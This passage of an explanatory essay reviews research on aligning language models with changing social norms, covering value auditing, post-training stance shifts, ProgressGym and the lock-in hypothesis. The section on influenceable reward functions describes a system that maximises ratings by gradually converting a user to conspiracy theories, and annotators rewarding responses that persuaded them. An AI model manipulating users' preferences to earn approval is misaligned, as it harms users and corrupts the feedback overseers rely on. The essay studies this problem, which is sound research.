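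They also argue that some uncertainty about the goal is useful. A tutoring system that was certain its goal was to minimise wrong answers might keep giving a struggling student easy exercises. A system that allowed for other goals could try a harder exercise and learn from the result. Similarly, courts can interpret an old law in a new situation, and legislators can amend it. The benefit comes from leaving the goal open to correction, not from being unable to predict what the system will do.

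Stańczak and colleagues warn against assuming that engineers could eventually complete the contract. They want the people a system affects to help decide its goals, and to keep doing so as their values change. But they do not say who should decide when those people disagree.

### Auditing a target that can change

A model is hard to audit if its developer promises only to follow society's current expectations, because the developer can defend almost any answer by picking a group that agrees with that answer. An auditor needs to know in advance which answers would count as failures.

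Dated versions of the rules solve part of this problem. Suppose an old model passes 90% of the tests under last year's rules. The new model passes 92% under the same rules, but only 80% under this year's. The pass rate from one year to the next has fallen by 10 points:

80 − 90 = (92 − 90) + (80 − 92) = 2 − 12

The model improved by 2 points under the old rules, but the change of rules lowered its score by 12. An auditor who ran only the current tests each year would think the model had got worse. To separate the two effects, the developer has to keep the old rules, tests and models.

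Some rules will still contain terms that are open to interpretation, such as "reasonable" or "harmful". Auditors can give the same answers to several reviewers and measure how often the reviewers agree beyond chance. If agreement is low, the pass rate depends heavily on who reviewed the answers, and the developer may need to clarify the rule. Stańczak and colleagues accept that developers need better tools for measuring how written principles affect behaviour, and suggest comparing the distribution of a model's outputs before and after adding a rule.

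The objection is therefore strong against a developer that keeps no record of its target, and much weaker against one that publishes each version and tests its model against it. But these tests check only whether the model follows the rules, not whether the developer chose the right ones.

### Which training stage sets a model's values

A developer who decides that a norm has changed still has to change the model. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) studied which stage of post-training would make such a change. They trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and saved copies during training. Each copy answered 550 questions five times, covering 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

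Supervised fine-tuning changed these stances quickly. One Llama model became 38 percentage points more neutral on immigration after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and most of the shift came in the first 9% of training. The same model became 15 points more supportive after training on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions. These shifts matched the stances in the data, where 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Developers normally use both data sets to teach models to follow instructions, so they can change a model's stance on immigration without meaning to.

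Bhatia and colleagues conclude that ordinary preference training then has little further effect. They tested DPO, reinforcement learning with a reward model (PPO), and SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of a supportive answer after training with each method on the UltraFeedback preference data.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
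|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +5 | +7 | +11 |
| Immigration | +11 | +2 | +18 |
| Climate change | +20 | +1 | +27 |

Several of these changes are not small. On the topic of climate change, SimPO has a larger effect than the 15-point shift from fine-tuning on Alpaca. "Little effect" therefore describes DPO's changes in support better than it describes the others.

The paper's explanation is that the preferred and rejected responses in standard data sets usually express similar values and differ mostly in style. To test this, the researchers created a pair of responses to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. When they labelled the supportive responses as preferred, DPO moved a Llama model 53 points towards supporting immigration, while SimPO moved it 15 points and PPO hardly at all. Only the DPO result clearly fits the explanation, because SimPO and PPO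 had produced shifts at least as large with the standard data, although the starting models may have differed.

New preference labels collected after a norm changes could therefore barely move a model's stance. Pairs that contrast the old view with the new one should work better, at least with DPO, and new examples for supervised fine-tuning might too. But when Bhatia and colleagues labelled the opposing responses as preferred, DPO shifted the model only part of the way, so reversing an established stance may be harder than strengthening it. They did not study pretraining, which Itzhak and colleagues found to matter more than instruction data for cognitive biases. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that reports a similar role for supervised fine-tuning in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini models.

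New pretraining text would also update what a model learns about society. Grieve, Bartl and colleagues (2024), in *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling*, argue that every language model represents the language of particular people, situations and periods, and becomes outdated unless developers keep adding current text. But they note that even a perfectly representative sample of English would contain racist views, because some English speakers express them. Such a sample shows how people write, which can differ from how they think a model should behave. Grieve and colleagues suggest giving more weight to groups whose outlook society wants to encourage.

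### Learning from nine centuries of text

Developers could also try to predict how norms will change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a test of this from 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022. For each century, they trained a small and a large Llama 3 model on that century's text to stand in for people of the time. They used a questionnaire to compare the models' values on 19 dimensions, such as moral choices and views of the world.

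The test has three parts. In the first, a model has to track preferences as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to predict later values. In the third, its outputs also become training data for the simulated people, so it can speed up or hold back the changes it is meant to track.

The researchers compared retraining on each century's preferences with methods that extend past trends. For example, if the share of people who prefer a response rose from 30% to 40%, a straight-line forecast would put it at 50% in the next century. Neither approach was consistently better. With DPO, simple retraining scored slightly higher at anticipating later values (31.7 against 31.3), but extending the trend scored higher when the model could influence people (39.0 against 36.7). With reinforcement learning, extending the trend helped the model anticipate later values, but in the third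 part it damaged the model so badly that the test could not continue.

The researchers call these results exploratory and say their simulated people reflect historical values only to a limited extent. Most of the text is in English, and it over-represents people who could write and get published. The second and third parts also give higher scores for values closer to those of later centuries. That treats later values as better, so a model that correctly predicted a moral decline would count as having made progress.

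### Systems that influence their own judges

In most of these methods, people's preferences change independently of the model, which has to be updated to match. But a chatbot can also change the preferences that its developer later uses to judge it. For example, if a chatbot gradually persuades a user that the official paracetamol limit is too cautious, the user may give high ratings to answers they would once have found reckless.

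Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show how manipulation can be the best strategy for a system that can change its user's preferences. In their example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he dislikes at first but comes to want. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new preferences, so the total is 0 after two steps and +100 after three. If doing nothing scores 0, a system that maximises the total score will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist when it has three or more steps.

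Judging the system by a different version of Bob's preferences creates other problems:

| Preferences that count | What the best system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's preferences at each moment | Converts him, given enough time |
| His initial preferences | Leaves him alone if he started out disliking the theories, but keeps him a believer if he started as one |
| His final preferences | Converts him, even if it has only one step |
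| All the preferences he could come to have | Does nothing |

The paper compares eight such standards and finds that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The standard in the last row is too cautious because it allows the system to act only if every version of Bob would prefer the result to having no system. This would also rule out a teacher or therapist whose help he appreciated only afterwards.

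Carroll and colleagues liken ordinary preference training to the standard based on final preferences, because annotators judge a response after reading it. An annotator can therefore favour a response because it persuaded them, even if they would have objected to it beforehand. Regular retraining may not help, since a person the system has already changed may ask for more of the same. The examples show what an ideal optimiser would do, but they do not establish how often real chatbots change people in this way. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously hopeful, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

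### Could present views become locked in?

If a model learns people's current views and repeats them to millions of users, those views could become harder to change. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model this with one AI system and a group of users who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. The system learns from the users' beliefs, and the users learn from the system. Everyone treats what they hear as independent evidence, although some of it is their own opinion coming back to them. With N − 1 users, the group settles on a false belief if

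(N − 1) · λ₁ · λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is the weight the system gives each user's belief and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the system's. Suppose there are 100 users and both weights are 0.2. If each user starts with one unit of evidence, the system counts 100 × 0.2 = 20 units, and each user then counts 20 × 0.2 = 4 units from the system. The same evidence has become four times as heavy in one round trip. New observations add only one unit at a time, so the group soon ignores them and stays close to its early mistakes.

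The result depends on the system adding up its users' beliefs. If it averaged them instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the left-hand side would equal λ₂. Lock-in would then require people to trust the system more than themselves, however many users there were. The paper notes that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large number of users does not guarantee lock-in.

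In a simulation, 100 copies of a small OpenAI model repeatedly consulted an "authority" whose only information was the group's beliefs. On one topic, the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the copies' views began in two camps and were nearly identical after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the convergence partly reflects those instructions.

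The paper also offers evidence from real users in WildChat, where the variety of concepts in people's messages dropped suddenly after OpenAI released new GPT versions, and stayed lower. In some cases, however, variety increased over time, perhaps because people found more uses for the models. People's messages also depend on the tasks they bring to a chatbot, so less varied messages do not necessarily mean less varied opinions. Research on recommender systems, which could trap people in similar loops, has produced conflicting results. People can also check facts elsewhere, and models can learn from sources other than human opinion.

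Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. A developer could estimate this influence by giving a randomly chosen group of people access to a chatbot and surveying them alongside a group without it. If support for some practice rose by 10 points in the first group and 4 in the second, the estimated effect of access would be 6 points. This estimate could be too low, because people without access still talk to people who use chatbots and read text that chatbots helped to write. It also wouldn't show whether the users had been manipulated or had learned something true.
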